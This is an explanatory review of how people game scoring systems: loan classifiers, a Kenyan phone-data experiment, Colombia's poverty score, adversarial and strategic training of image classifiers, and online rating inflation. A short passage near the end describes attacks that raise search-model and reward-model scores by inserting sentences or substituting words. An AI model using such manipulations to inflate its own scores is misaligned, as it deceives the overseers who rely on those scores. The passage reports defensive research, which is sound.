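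With recourse and equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, every bad borrower ended up improving from most starting points, but good borrowers still had to pay. Other starting points produced a cycle. When most lenders were moderate, bad borrowers went back to faking because it was cheaper. Lenders then lost money and became stricter, bad borrowers began to improve again, and lenders relaxed. Good borrowers did best in these cycles because they soon stopped paying anything.

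The payoffs in this model are illustrative, so its percentages are a poor guide to real credit markets. The model still casts doubt on retraining the classifier as often as possible, a natural defence, because the researchers found that faster retraining could push the system towards outcomes in which unqualified borrowers mostly fake.

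## Measuring gaming in the field and correcting for it

The loan examples assumed that the bank knows what it costs an applicant to fake a point. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured such costs in Kenya by paying people to change how they used their phones. They then built decision rules that account for gaming and tested them with real money. They know of no earlier experiment that tested such rules on people.

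### A phone app in Nairobi

Many Kenyan lenders offer small loans by phone and decide whether to lend based on the applicant's phone habits. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster studied a lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its lending rule and took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app ran in the background and recorded calls, texts, battery level, location and use of other apps. The researchers calculated more than 1,000 measures of behaviour from these records.

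Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge, and a week later the researchers paid them. In some weeks people got a fixed sum whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening. A few payments were negative, so participants lost money each time they did the chosen behaviour.

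In the last eight weeks, the challenges imitated a lender's scoring system. For example, the app might offer up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use made them look like a high earner. There were eight such targets, including looking intelligent, married or good with technology. Making more calls does not make anyone richer, so a participant who made more calls to win the money was gaming the app.

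Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) randomly varied whether the decision rule was an ordinary one or one that accounted for gaming, and whether participants could see it. Their online appendix gives an example of what a participant might see: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Sliders in the app calculated the payment for any number of calls and texts. Participants who could not see the rule knew only what the app was meant to predict.

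### What each behaviour costs to change

The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount a costs a person ½ca², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Under this assumption, each extra text is more of a nuisance to send than the last. Someone who earns p for each text does best by sending p/c more, so the researchers could estimate c from how people responded to the random payments. If people who earn one cent per text send 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29, or about 0.035.

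| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts cost less than calls, and making a call was easier than getting someone else to make one. Complicated measures, such as the average length of evening calls, hardly changed. How easy a behaviour was to change had little to do with how useful it was for prediction. The phone's average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors, and people could raise it by plugging the phone in.

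The formula fitted reasonably well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, although people responded less to negative payments. The individual estimates are much less certain than they look in the table. Over 7,966 person-weeks, paying people one cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. Björkegren and colleagues list the effects for five behaviours, and none is statistically significant by itself. Across all the behaviours they paid for, the response was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

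People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Choosing weights that allow for the response

An ordinary method chooses the weights that best predict income from people's normal behaviour. The robust method also accounts for how the weights would change that behaviour. If x is someone's normal number of texts and β is the weight on texts, the researchers expect x + β/c texts once the rule is in use. They then choose the weights that best predict income from these changed numbers.

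Suppose a lender wants to predict income from texts and calls. Among people with no reason to game the score, each text above the average goes with 3 more points of income, and each call above the average with 2 more. Only half of the applicants can send extra texts, and nobody can change their number of calls. Each point of score raises an applicant's payoff by 1, and sending *a* extra texts lowers it by *a*²/2.

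With a weight of 3 on texts, the applicants who can send more will send three more, which adds 9 points to their scores. If the lender subtracts the average gain of 4.5 points from everyone, it will still overrate the people who sent extra texts by 4.5 points and underrate everyone else by the same amount.

If the lender halves the weight to 1.5, the same applicants send only 1.5 extra texts, and each text counts for half as much. Their scores rise by 2.25 points instead of 9. On the other hand, the lender now gives too little credit to people who normally send a lot of texts. If the number of texts has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the number of calls, the average squared errors are:

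| Weight on texts | Error from gaming | Error from underusing texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The best weight is just under 1.5, so texts count for less than calls even though they predict income better. The lender should still use texts, because they contain some information. If people who text more also tend to call more, the lender should raise the weight on calls to recover part of what it lost.

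The rules for guessing income in Kenya changed in a similar way. Higher earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule paid 0.625 shillings for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and it deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts sent by 73%. It dropped texts received and instead deducted 0.121 shillings for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that was somewhat harder to manipulate.

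A feature that is easy to change should sometimes get more weight. If the people a lender is looking for are also the best at gaming, gaming helps identify them. In one of the researchers' simulations of this case, even an ordinary rule became more accurate once people responded to it, and the robust rule, which used increased weights, was more accurate still.

Many companies instead wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it on the new data. In another simulation, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining alternated between two bad rules, because each new rule didn't account for the response it would cause. The robust rule's error was about 7.

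### Accuracy with secret and disclosed rules

To test the rules, the researchers compared what each person earned with what they deserved. In the intelligence challenge, for example, someone who scored above the median on a reasoning test deserved 1,000 shillings, and everyone else deserved nothing. The figures below are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes, averaged over all eight targets.

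| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to game it. When participants could see the rule, it reduced the error by 51 cents, or 11% (p = 0.021), across about 2,500 person-weeks. For income alone, the improvement was 19 cents across only 164 person-weeks and could easily be due to chance. The seven-cent difference when the rule was secret was not statistically significant either.

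Some participants had earlier earned money for changing the same behaviours, which might have made their responses unusually easy to predict. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded them, the gain under disclosure was still 57 cents.

The experiment also measured how much accuracy an institution loses by revealing its rule. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, and disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 11%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would raise error by 9.3%. That estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

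When people could see what the app rewarded, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour across all the challenges were in the profitable direction, compared with 39% when the rule was secret. Someone trying to look rich without knowing the rule was therefore more likely to lose money than to gain it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites the Kenyan data as evidence against models in which everyone responds perfectly, because responses varied widely even among people who knew the rule.

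None of the rules was good at finding high earners. Phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the variation in income or reasoning test scores, so using it reduced the typical error by only about 1%. Paying everyone the same amount, which nobody can game, would have been almost as accurate for those two targets.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated loss of accuracy from transparency has changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported 23% for ordinary rules and about 8% for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. The 2025 text has 23% and 9.3%, and the August 2026 appendix repeats the errors on which those figures are based. In every version, the robust rules lose less than half as much accuracy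 as the ordinary ones.

The paper's claims have become more modest. The 2020 title described the learning as "manipulation-proof", and the abstract compared the method with standard supervised learning in general. The current abstract claims an advantage only over standard linear models such as LASSO, a common technique that keeps a few useful features and drops the rest.

The choice of targets probably makes the gain look larger than it would usually be. Before the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues filed a plan with the AEA RCT Registry to compare the two kinds of rule on about 1,200 participants. During the experiment, they began to favour targets for which the ordinary and robust rules differed substantially, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming.

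The researchers also report mistakes that could have put the robust rules at a disadvantage. For instance, a coding error slightly distorted the estimates of gaming ability until the final week. They calculate that the typical robust rule they tested would still achieve 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

The model greatly overestimated the error of ordinary rules once participants could see them, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For robust rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The researchers think the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage gaming. If so, rough estimates of how hard gaming is may be good enough.

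Rough estimates are much cheaper to get. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. One respondent said that anyone paid by the second for calls could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Still, the model predicted that a disclosed income rule based on the guesses would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs.

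An even simpler approach is to drop the most easily changed half of the behaviours and fit an ordinary rule to the rest. For income, the predicted error was $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's. For intelligence, dropping them made the rule very slightly worse than leaving them in. The model behind these predictions exaggerated the damage to ordinary rules, so the real advantage of any of these corrections is probably smaller.

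### Colombia's poverty score

The Kenyan researchers created the incentives they studied. In Colombia, the government created much larger incentives when it began using a poverty score to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance. Officials interviewed families about their housing, schooling, income and household, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less.

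If nobody is gaming a score, about as many families should fall just above a cut-off as just below it. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores began to bunch just below the cut-off when local officials learned the formula. The working paper, Camacho and Conover (2010), covers about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Up to 1997, there was no significant drop in the number of families at the cut-off score of 47. The government explained the formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997, and a sharp drop appeared in 1998.

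The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. The formula does not by itself produce more scores below 47 than above it. A recession in 1999 made many people poorer, but that would not create a sudden drop at one score. Separate household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from their answers, showed no drop at 47 in 1993, 1997 or 2003. Municipalities moving on to poorer neighbourhoods did not explain the drop either.

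Some of the records were plainly false. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of people in the 1993 household survey. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the drop at 47 remained, so most of the cheating must have involved false answers rather than a changed final score.

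Families may have lied too, but much of the evidence points to local politicians, who could offer insurance in return for votes. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only among interviews from the six months before an election. The threat model for such a score therefore has to include the officials who enter the data as well as the applicants.

In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had altered scores, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Bunching shows that people gamed the score and roughly when they started, but not how hard each answer was to change, which a designer would need to know to correct the weights. For the second round of interviews, which started in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret.

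### Small rewards and one-week rules

The Kenyan rewards were similar in size to local phone loans, which averaged $4.80, but small compared with health insurance or a mortgage. Under the robust income rule, ten extra calls earned a participant about five cents. Larger rewards could change how people game the system as well as how much they do it. Few people would buy 30 SIM cards for a $10 prize, and the cost estimates come from people who changed their own habits by hand.

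Participants also had little time to learn. Each challenge lasted a week, and the researchers deliberately avoided giving anyone a secret rule for a target after showing them a disclosed rule for the same target. A real lender may use the same rule for months while its customers share what they learn about it. If a secret rule gradually leaks, its accuracy will fall, and disclosing it will cause a smaller loss than the 23% measured in the experiment, which applies to a rule that people have not yet worked out.

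How hard it is to game the system can change when phone companies adjust their prices or somebody finds an easier trick, so a lender using the robust method would have to keep measuring it. In Colombia, the drop at the cut-off nearly doubled between 1998 and 2001, so an estimate from the first year would have badly understated later gaming.

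## Training classifiers against opponents with their own goals

In the loan and phone examples, everyone wanted a higher score, so the designer only had to find out how far they would go to get one. Many classifiers choose among several labels, so a designer may also have to guess which wrong labels an opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues based a training method on such guesses. They compared it with adversarial training, which needs no guess because it defends against every kind of error.

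### Defending against every possible goal

A classifier f receives an input x, such as a photo, and predicts its label. The loss ℓ is 0 if the prediction matches the true label y and 1 if it does not. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training instead solves

min over f of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the adversary can make. In the experiments below, the adversary could raise or lower each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would hardly notice. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging change to each image, E averages these losses, and the outer minimum finds the classifier with the lowest average.

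To compare adversaries with other opponents, Ehrenberg and colleagues give every opponent a utility function u(y, ŷ). This is what the opponent gains, between 0 and 1, when an input whose true label is y receives the label ŷ. An adversary gains 1 from every wrong label and 0 from the right one, so its utility is the same as the classifier's loss. The adversarial objective is then equivalent to

min over f of max over u in Λ of E[ ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u)) ]

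where Λ contains every possible utility function and δ_u is the change that gains most for an opponent with utility u.

The two are equal because every opponent has to choose a change from Δ, and no change in Δ causes more loss than the one an adversary would choose. No utility function can therefore lead to a higher average loss than the adversary's, which is in Λ and so is the worst case. Adversarial training in effect prepares the classifier for an opponent who could have any goal.

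### Defending only against plausible goals

Strategic training replaces Λ with a smaller set, U, of goals that an opponent might plausibly have. Suppose an online marketplace uses software to sort photos of antiques into three price bands. A seller wants an item classed as dearer but never as cheaper, so the seller's utility function is:

| True band | Classed as cheap | Classed as mid-range | Classed as dear |
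|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-range | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the software sees a photo of a mid-range vase and gives a 55% probability that the vase is mid-range, 35% that it is cheap and 10% that it is expensive. Adversarial training searches for the small change to the photo that most reduces the probability of "mid-range", which will probably push the photo towards "cheap". The software then learns to resist a change that no seller would make. Strategic training searches for the change that most increases the probability of "expensive". It does not alter photos of expensive items, because their sellers have nothing to gain.

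In general, if T is the set of labels the opponent would gain from, strategic training uses the change

δ_u = argmax over δ in Δ of [ max over y′ in T of p(y′ | x + δ) ]

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. A computer finds this change approximately. It works out how altering each pixel would affect the probability, takes a small step in the most useful direction, and repeats this several times while keeping the total change within Δ. It then adjusts the classifier to give the altered photo its true label. As the classifier changes, so does the best attack on it, so the computer calculates new attacks throughout training.

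A designer does not need to know exactly what each seller wants, because training against one broad goal can also protect against the narrower goals it includes. For example, one seller may be happy with any higher price band, while another wants only the top one. Training against the first seller also protects against the second, because the first gains from every error that benefits the second.

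Some sets of goals have no single broadest goal, so the computer has to search for the worst one. With ten labels, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign a desired wrong label to each true label. But each image has only one true label, so the computer needs to compare only nine wrong labels per image.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already trained classifiers to resist only certain label changes, chosen by how harmful each error would be. This can lead to a different defence from one based on opponents' goals. For example, a marketplace might lose most when its software classes expensive items as cheap, but no seller would try to cause that error.

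Past attacks can also help a designer work out what opponents want. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with simulated opponents who each wanted the classifier to give one particular wrong label to each class of image. When these opponents attacked an undefended classifier, every target could be inferred from its wrong answers. When they attacked an adversarially trained one, many attacks failed, and only 54% of the wrong answers matched the intended target. All the targets could still be identified from the exact change to each image, but finding that change requires the original, and a marketplace rarely has the photo that a seller would have posted honestly.

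### Results on photos of animals and vehicles

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photos in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, from 93.1% to 79.8% on unaltered photos, but raised it from 0% to 45.5% on photos altered by an adversary.

Ehrenberg and colleagues then tested opponents who gained only from errors across the two broad categories, such as a dog classed as a truck, and opponents who gained only from errors within a category, such as a dog classed as a cat. The figures are percentages of photos classified correctly:

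| Training method | Unaltered photos | Across-category opponent | Within-category opponent | True adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Strategic, across categories | 85.1 | 73.4 | – | 33.4 |
| Strategic, within categories | 78.9 | – | 52.5 | 40.7 |

Strategic training worked best against across-category opponents. It raised accuracy under attack by 6 points and accuracy on unaltered photos by 5.3 points, but it was 12.1 points worse against a true adversary. Against within-category opponents, it raised accuracy under attack by only 2.9 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by 0.9 points.

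The difference likely arises because adversaries mostly cause within-category errors anyway, since a dog is easier to pass off as a cat than as a truck. Adversarial training therefore already focuses on the errors a within-category opponent wants, so knowing that opponent's goal adds little.

In the test closest to the seller's case, opponents wanted each photo classified as something higher in a ranking of the classes, and the test used ten random rankings. Strategic training raised ResNet18's accuracy under attack from 58.5% to 61.0% and its accuracy on unaltered photos from 81.7% to 83.3%. It lowered accuracy against a true adversary from 48.0% to 37.6%.

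Results on other images were mixed. On German road signs, strategic training led by 9.5 points against opponents who wanted a sign mistaken for another of the same shape. But each method had used the batch size (the number of images processed at a time) that suited it, and with the same batch size the lead shrank to 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 categories, about 95% of possible errors cross categories, so defending against all of those is nearly the same as defending against an adversary who wants any error. ResNet18 gained only 0.6 points under attack.

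These experiments used image benchmarks and simulated opponents, so no real person stood to gain from a misclassification. Strategic training makes the opponent's goal more realistic, but the experiments kept the usual assumption that the opponent can only change an image within the limits set by Δ. A real seller might also change the lighting or hide a crack, which alters a photo far more than Δ allows.

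### The price of defending against too much

Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how many inputs people manipulate. If across-category opponents attack a random share of photos, the CIFAR-10 results imply these overall accuracies:

| Share of photos attacked | Ordinary training | Strategic training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.4% | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 83.9% | 78.6% |
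| 20% | 74.5% | 82.8% | 77.3% |

Strategic training produces fewer mistakes overall than ordinary training when opponents attack more than about 10% of photos, and adversarial training does so above about 16%. Below those shares, each defence causes more mistakes on unmanipulated photos than it prevents on manipulated ones. This calculation counts all mistakes equally and assumes a fixed share of attacks. In practice, opponents would probably attack an undefended classifier more often, because their attacks would always succeed.

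Better training methods have reduced the accuracy that adversarially trained models lose on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. On the main CIFAR-10 test, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. The most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones, far more than the ResNet18 that Ehrenberg and colleagues used for comparison. The results from Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore do not show how much strategic training would add to the best current defences.

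Strategic training can also take longer. Training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the ordinary method, 70 with the adversarial method and 120 with the strategic one.

### When the designer guesses wrong

A designer who misjudges an opponent's goal may leave a classifier vulnerable to the errors that the opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested an opponent who knew which errors a classifier had learned to resist and aimed for the others. Under this attack, the accuracy of VGG, an older image network, fell to 23.8% when it had been trained against across-category opponents, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained version. An undefended version got almost nothing right, so learning to resist some errors gave partial protection against others.

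As a hedge, they propose training mostly against the expected goal and sometimes against others. A designer who is 80% confident that sellers want higher-priced labels could use that goal in 80% of training batches and pick another at random in the rest.

They tested the hedge on opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class. When the guess about their goals was right, strategic training still beat adversarial training even when other goals made up 80% of the training mix. When the guess was wrong, a larger share of other goals reduced the damage, but against the worst opponent even a completely random mix did worse than adversarial training.

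A roughly correct guess about the opponent's goal was much safer. In one test, the designer expected an opponent who was easy to resist but faced the worst of the opponents who wanted only across-category errors. When other goals made up about 70% of the mix, strategic training did slightly better than adversarial training. Knowing the general kind of error an opponent wants can be useful even if the designer gets the exact target wrong.

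A wrong guess also matters less when attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against across-category opponents was 5.3 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unaltered photos and 12.1 points less accurate against a true adversary. It would therefore make fewer mistakes overall as long as adversaries attacked fewer than about 30% of photos. That advantage would matter little if a single successful attack could be disastrous.

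Wrong assumptions about how much opponents will spend can be just as harmful. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) models fraudsters who spend more to disguise a $2,000 transaction than a $200 one. It describes one defence built for opponents who have the same budget for every case, and another for opponents who spend more when they stand to gain more.

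On data from about 300,000 home-loan applicants, the equal-budget defence did little against profit-seeking opponents, and at some settings it increased their profits. The profit-based defence also helped against opponents with equal budgets. In these tests, the profit-based defence is the better choice for a designer who does not know which kind of opponent to expect.

Sometimes neither defence is necessary. Kireev and colleagues found that a classifier for detecting Twitter bots was 77.5% accurate with all its features and 77.3% accurate without the ones that opponents could change. Dropping those features reduced accuracy much more in the other two tasks, from 75.5% to 68.5% for fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans.

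### Credit records and written text

Researchers have since applied strategic training to neural networks that make yes-or-no decisions from records. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, simulate each person's best response to the classifier, then account for how each adjustment to the classifier would change that response.

The method beat ordinary training on seven of nine datasets, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. When people gamed the classifier, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.5% for predicting which customers would leave a bank, and from 61.2% to 64.2% on a set of credit records. Some of the other gains were within the margin of error.

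The experiments also show that a weak simulated opponent can make a classifier look safer than it is. An older method of calculating people's responses found that 5% of cases in the credit data could game an undefended network, while the new method found 21%. Geary and colleagues warn that their defence can wrongly reject people who would never have gamed the system, leaving them to manipulate their data or accept the rejection.

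Other recent work models uncertainty about manipulation costs or the classifier's rule, rather than the opponent's goal. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers a range of possible manipulation costs that depends on the classifier. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), an institution can announce several possible rules and keep secret which one it will use. Cautious users change their data only if the change would satisfy every announced rule. This can discourage gaming, but it can also make qualified people do more than the real rule requires. The tests in this work again used simulated behaviour.

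The nearest equivalent for text is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, where Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained search models and reward models so that certain manipulations would not raise a text's score. Like the seller, their simulated opponent tries only to raise the score, although the researchers do not present the method as strategic training.

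As with images, a defence against one method of attack may not work against another. Before a search-ranking model was trained against manipulation, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 21.1% of attempts. The success rate fell to 0.2% after training against such insertions, but was 23.0% after training against small spelling and word changes.

Combining several kinds of training gave broader protection without the large loss of accuracy seen in image models. The ranking model's average score on ordinary search tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's score on preference tests fell from 63.3 to 62.9. The opponents' one-way goal may not be the reason accuracy held up, because a general adversarial method also improved the ranking model's ordinary performance.

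Even with this protection, an opponent who could make hundreds of word substitutions pushed an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking in 92.4% of attempts. Tamber and colleagues allowed so many substitutions to reveal differences between defences, and a seller rewriting a product description by hand would be unlikely to try that many.

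## Why ratings rise without better service

A client may give a freelancer five stars for poor work just to avoid guilt or an argument. Unlike a seller who alters a photo to get a better grade for their own goods, the client raises someone else's score. This is still gaming, because it changes the information the rating system receives without changing the quality of the work. When many clients do it, they cause rating inflation, a rise in ratings that does not reflect a rise in raters' satisfaction.

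In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) measured this rise in ratings in a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Only an employer who had hired a worker could rate them, so fake reviews explain little of the rise.

### From 33% to 85% perfect scores

Employers score each worker on six qualities, such as skill and communication, and the platform combines the scores into a rating from 1 to 5. In their full manuscript, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) report that the share of perfect ratings grew from 33% to 85% over six years, although their charts run from 2007 to 2016. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and almost half of that increase came in 2007.

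Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out durable goods and a service that sends a nearby provider to the customer. The rises were only a few tenths of a star, from averages that were mostly high already. The last of these marketplaces chooses the provider for the customer, so customers could not have raised its ratings by picking better providers.

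In the labour market, the researchers found the same rise in ratings among first-time employers, first-time workers, cheap jobs and expensive ones. A change in who used the site therefore does not explain the rise. Clients might still have become happier, so the researchers looked for other signs of what clients thought.

### What clients reported in private

For a time the platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. At first it asked whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project. The table compares their answers with the public ratings they gave for the same job.

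| Would hire again? | Share of employers | Gave 1 star in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 0% | 96% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 0% | 71% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 2% | 34% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 29% | 16% |

Of the employers who would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. Employers almost never praised a worker in private but criticised them in public.

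In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. Nine months is a short period, but happier clients would be unlikely to lower the scores that workers could not see.

### What clients wrote

Filippas and colleagues used the text of reviews, which covers the whole period, to estimate how much of the rise in ratings was inflation. They fitted a model to 1,492 early reviews to predict star ratings from the words, then used it to estimate what later reviews would have earned by the early standards. The actual average rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model's average reached only 4.25. They attribute the 0.61-star difference, 68% of the rise, to inflation.

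A model fitted to 10,555 reviews from a later period put inflation's share of the increase in ratings at 57%. In an earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) estimated at least 35% to 45%, so the finding that the share is more than half depends partly on the method.

The researchers regard their estimates as minimums, because clients may also have started to write more warmly. But the estimates could also be too high. Words predict ratings imperfectly, and a model fitted to imperfect data tends to predict ratings close to its training average. If service really improved, the predicted ratings may therefore rise too little, and part of the improvement would be counted as inflation.

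In a simpler comparison that used no model, the researchers found identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015 and compared the ratings that went with them. Work that clients called "terrible" received an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Ratings also rose for "would not hire again" and for compliments such as "good job".

### The loop that drives ratings up

Workers lose future jobs when they get low ratings. A low rating can also hurt the client who gives it, because the worker may complain or refuse to work for them again, and the client may feel guilty. In a survey cited in the 2017 draft, 20% of the platform's employers had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

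These pressures explain why ratings are high, but they don't by themselves explain why ratings keep rising. That happens only if the same rating becomes more harmful over time. Suppose a client thinks a job deserves four stars. At the start of 2007, the average was 3.74, so the client could give four stars without worrying. By May 2016, the average was 4.85, and four stars put the worker far below it. A client who didn't want to hurt the worker had to give five. That five raised the average a little more, which made the next four-star rating slightly more harmful.

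Filippas and colleagues also built a model with only two ratings, good and bad. Suppose half of all workers are strong and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the rest succeed at 20%. A successful job is worth $100 to the client, and the next client pays a worker what they expect the work to be worth. If clients rate honestly, a worker earns $68 after a good rating and $32 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs $36. If nearly all clients give good ratings regardless of the result, a good rating means little and a worker earns about $50 after one, so a bad rating costs about $18.

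Now suppose a client values honesty at $5 and feels a fifth of the worker's loss as their own. When others are honest, a bad rating costs this client $7.20, so they give a good one. When nearly everyone else inflates, a bad rating costs them only $3.60, so they are willing to be honest. In the model, inflation therefore slows as it spreads and may stop before every client takes part. If all clients felt more than about 28% of the worker's loss, they would all inflate.

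The model matches the fast early rise in ratings and the slower rise later. But because it has only two ratings, it cannot show how a middling score becomes a bad one, so that part of the explanation depends on the argument about averages.

### When the platform published private ratings

In March 2015, after collecting private ratings for ten months, the platform began showing each worker's average on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers usually could not tell who had given which score.

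Private ratings began to rise immediately, but the text of reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues used 537,640 contracts to compare private scores with the scores they predicted from the text, measuring each employer against their own earlier behaviour. In their preferred estimate, the gap between actual and predicted scores widened at once by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale, then by about 0.01 points each month, for a total of roughly 0.2 points after a year.

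Clients had little reason to fear retaliation from workers who couldn't identify them, so the researchers conclude that many simply did not want to harm a worker's prospects. Another possible explanation they give is that workers started telling clients how much the private score mattered. The effect was small, and the study had no similar market for comparison where private ratings stayed private. Still, the timing is good evidence that clients inflate a rating when it starts to affect someone's work.

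Evidence from Airbnb also suggests that retaliation is only part of the problem. When the site hid reviews until both host and guest had written one, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) summarises work by Abrardi and colleagues, who found that personal contact between hosts and guests pushes ratings up.

### Four stars for a ride

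The meaning of a rating can shift a long way, as it has in ride-hailing. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, by Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), reports that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars. Uber warns drivers with low ratings and may remove those who do not improve, according to Stanford University's account of this research (2025). A joking guide in BuzzFeed News' *That Four-Star Rating You Left Could Cost Your Uber Driver Her Job* translates four stars as "This driver sucks, fire him slowly".

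The harm from a single low rating depends on how many ratings the driver has. Uber averages the last 500, so one four-star rating lowers a perfect average by 0.002 for an established driver and by 0.1 for a driver with ten ratings. Riders cannot easily tell which kind of driver they have, so five stars is the safe choice.

When ratings are inflated, high ratings may do little to identify excellent drivers, but lower ones can still help Uber find poor service. Athey and colleagues measured driving quality from braking and acceleration data and found that riders gave smoother trips higher ratings. In the later version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2024) report that drivers improved after warnings about low ratings.

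### Inflation without a worker to protect

Sympathy for workers may not be the only cause, because ratings of products have inflated too. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, by Janssen and Ribar (2025), covers about 5.45 million English-language reviews on the wine site Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the average that a model predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76.

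Ratings rose by 0.20 among expert reviewers, whom the study identified by measures such as their number of followers, and by 0.15 among the others. The data included at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the early reviews were disproportionately of wines with few reviews, which could account for some of the rise. Guilt about hurting a winemaker's job prospects seems unlikely to explain the rest.

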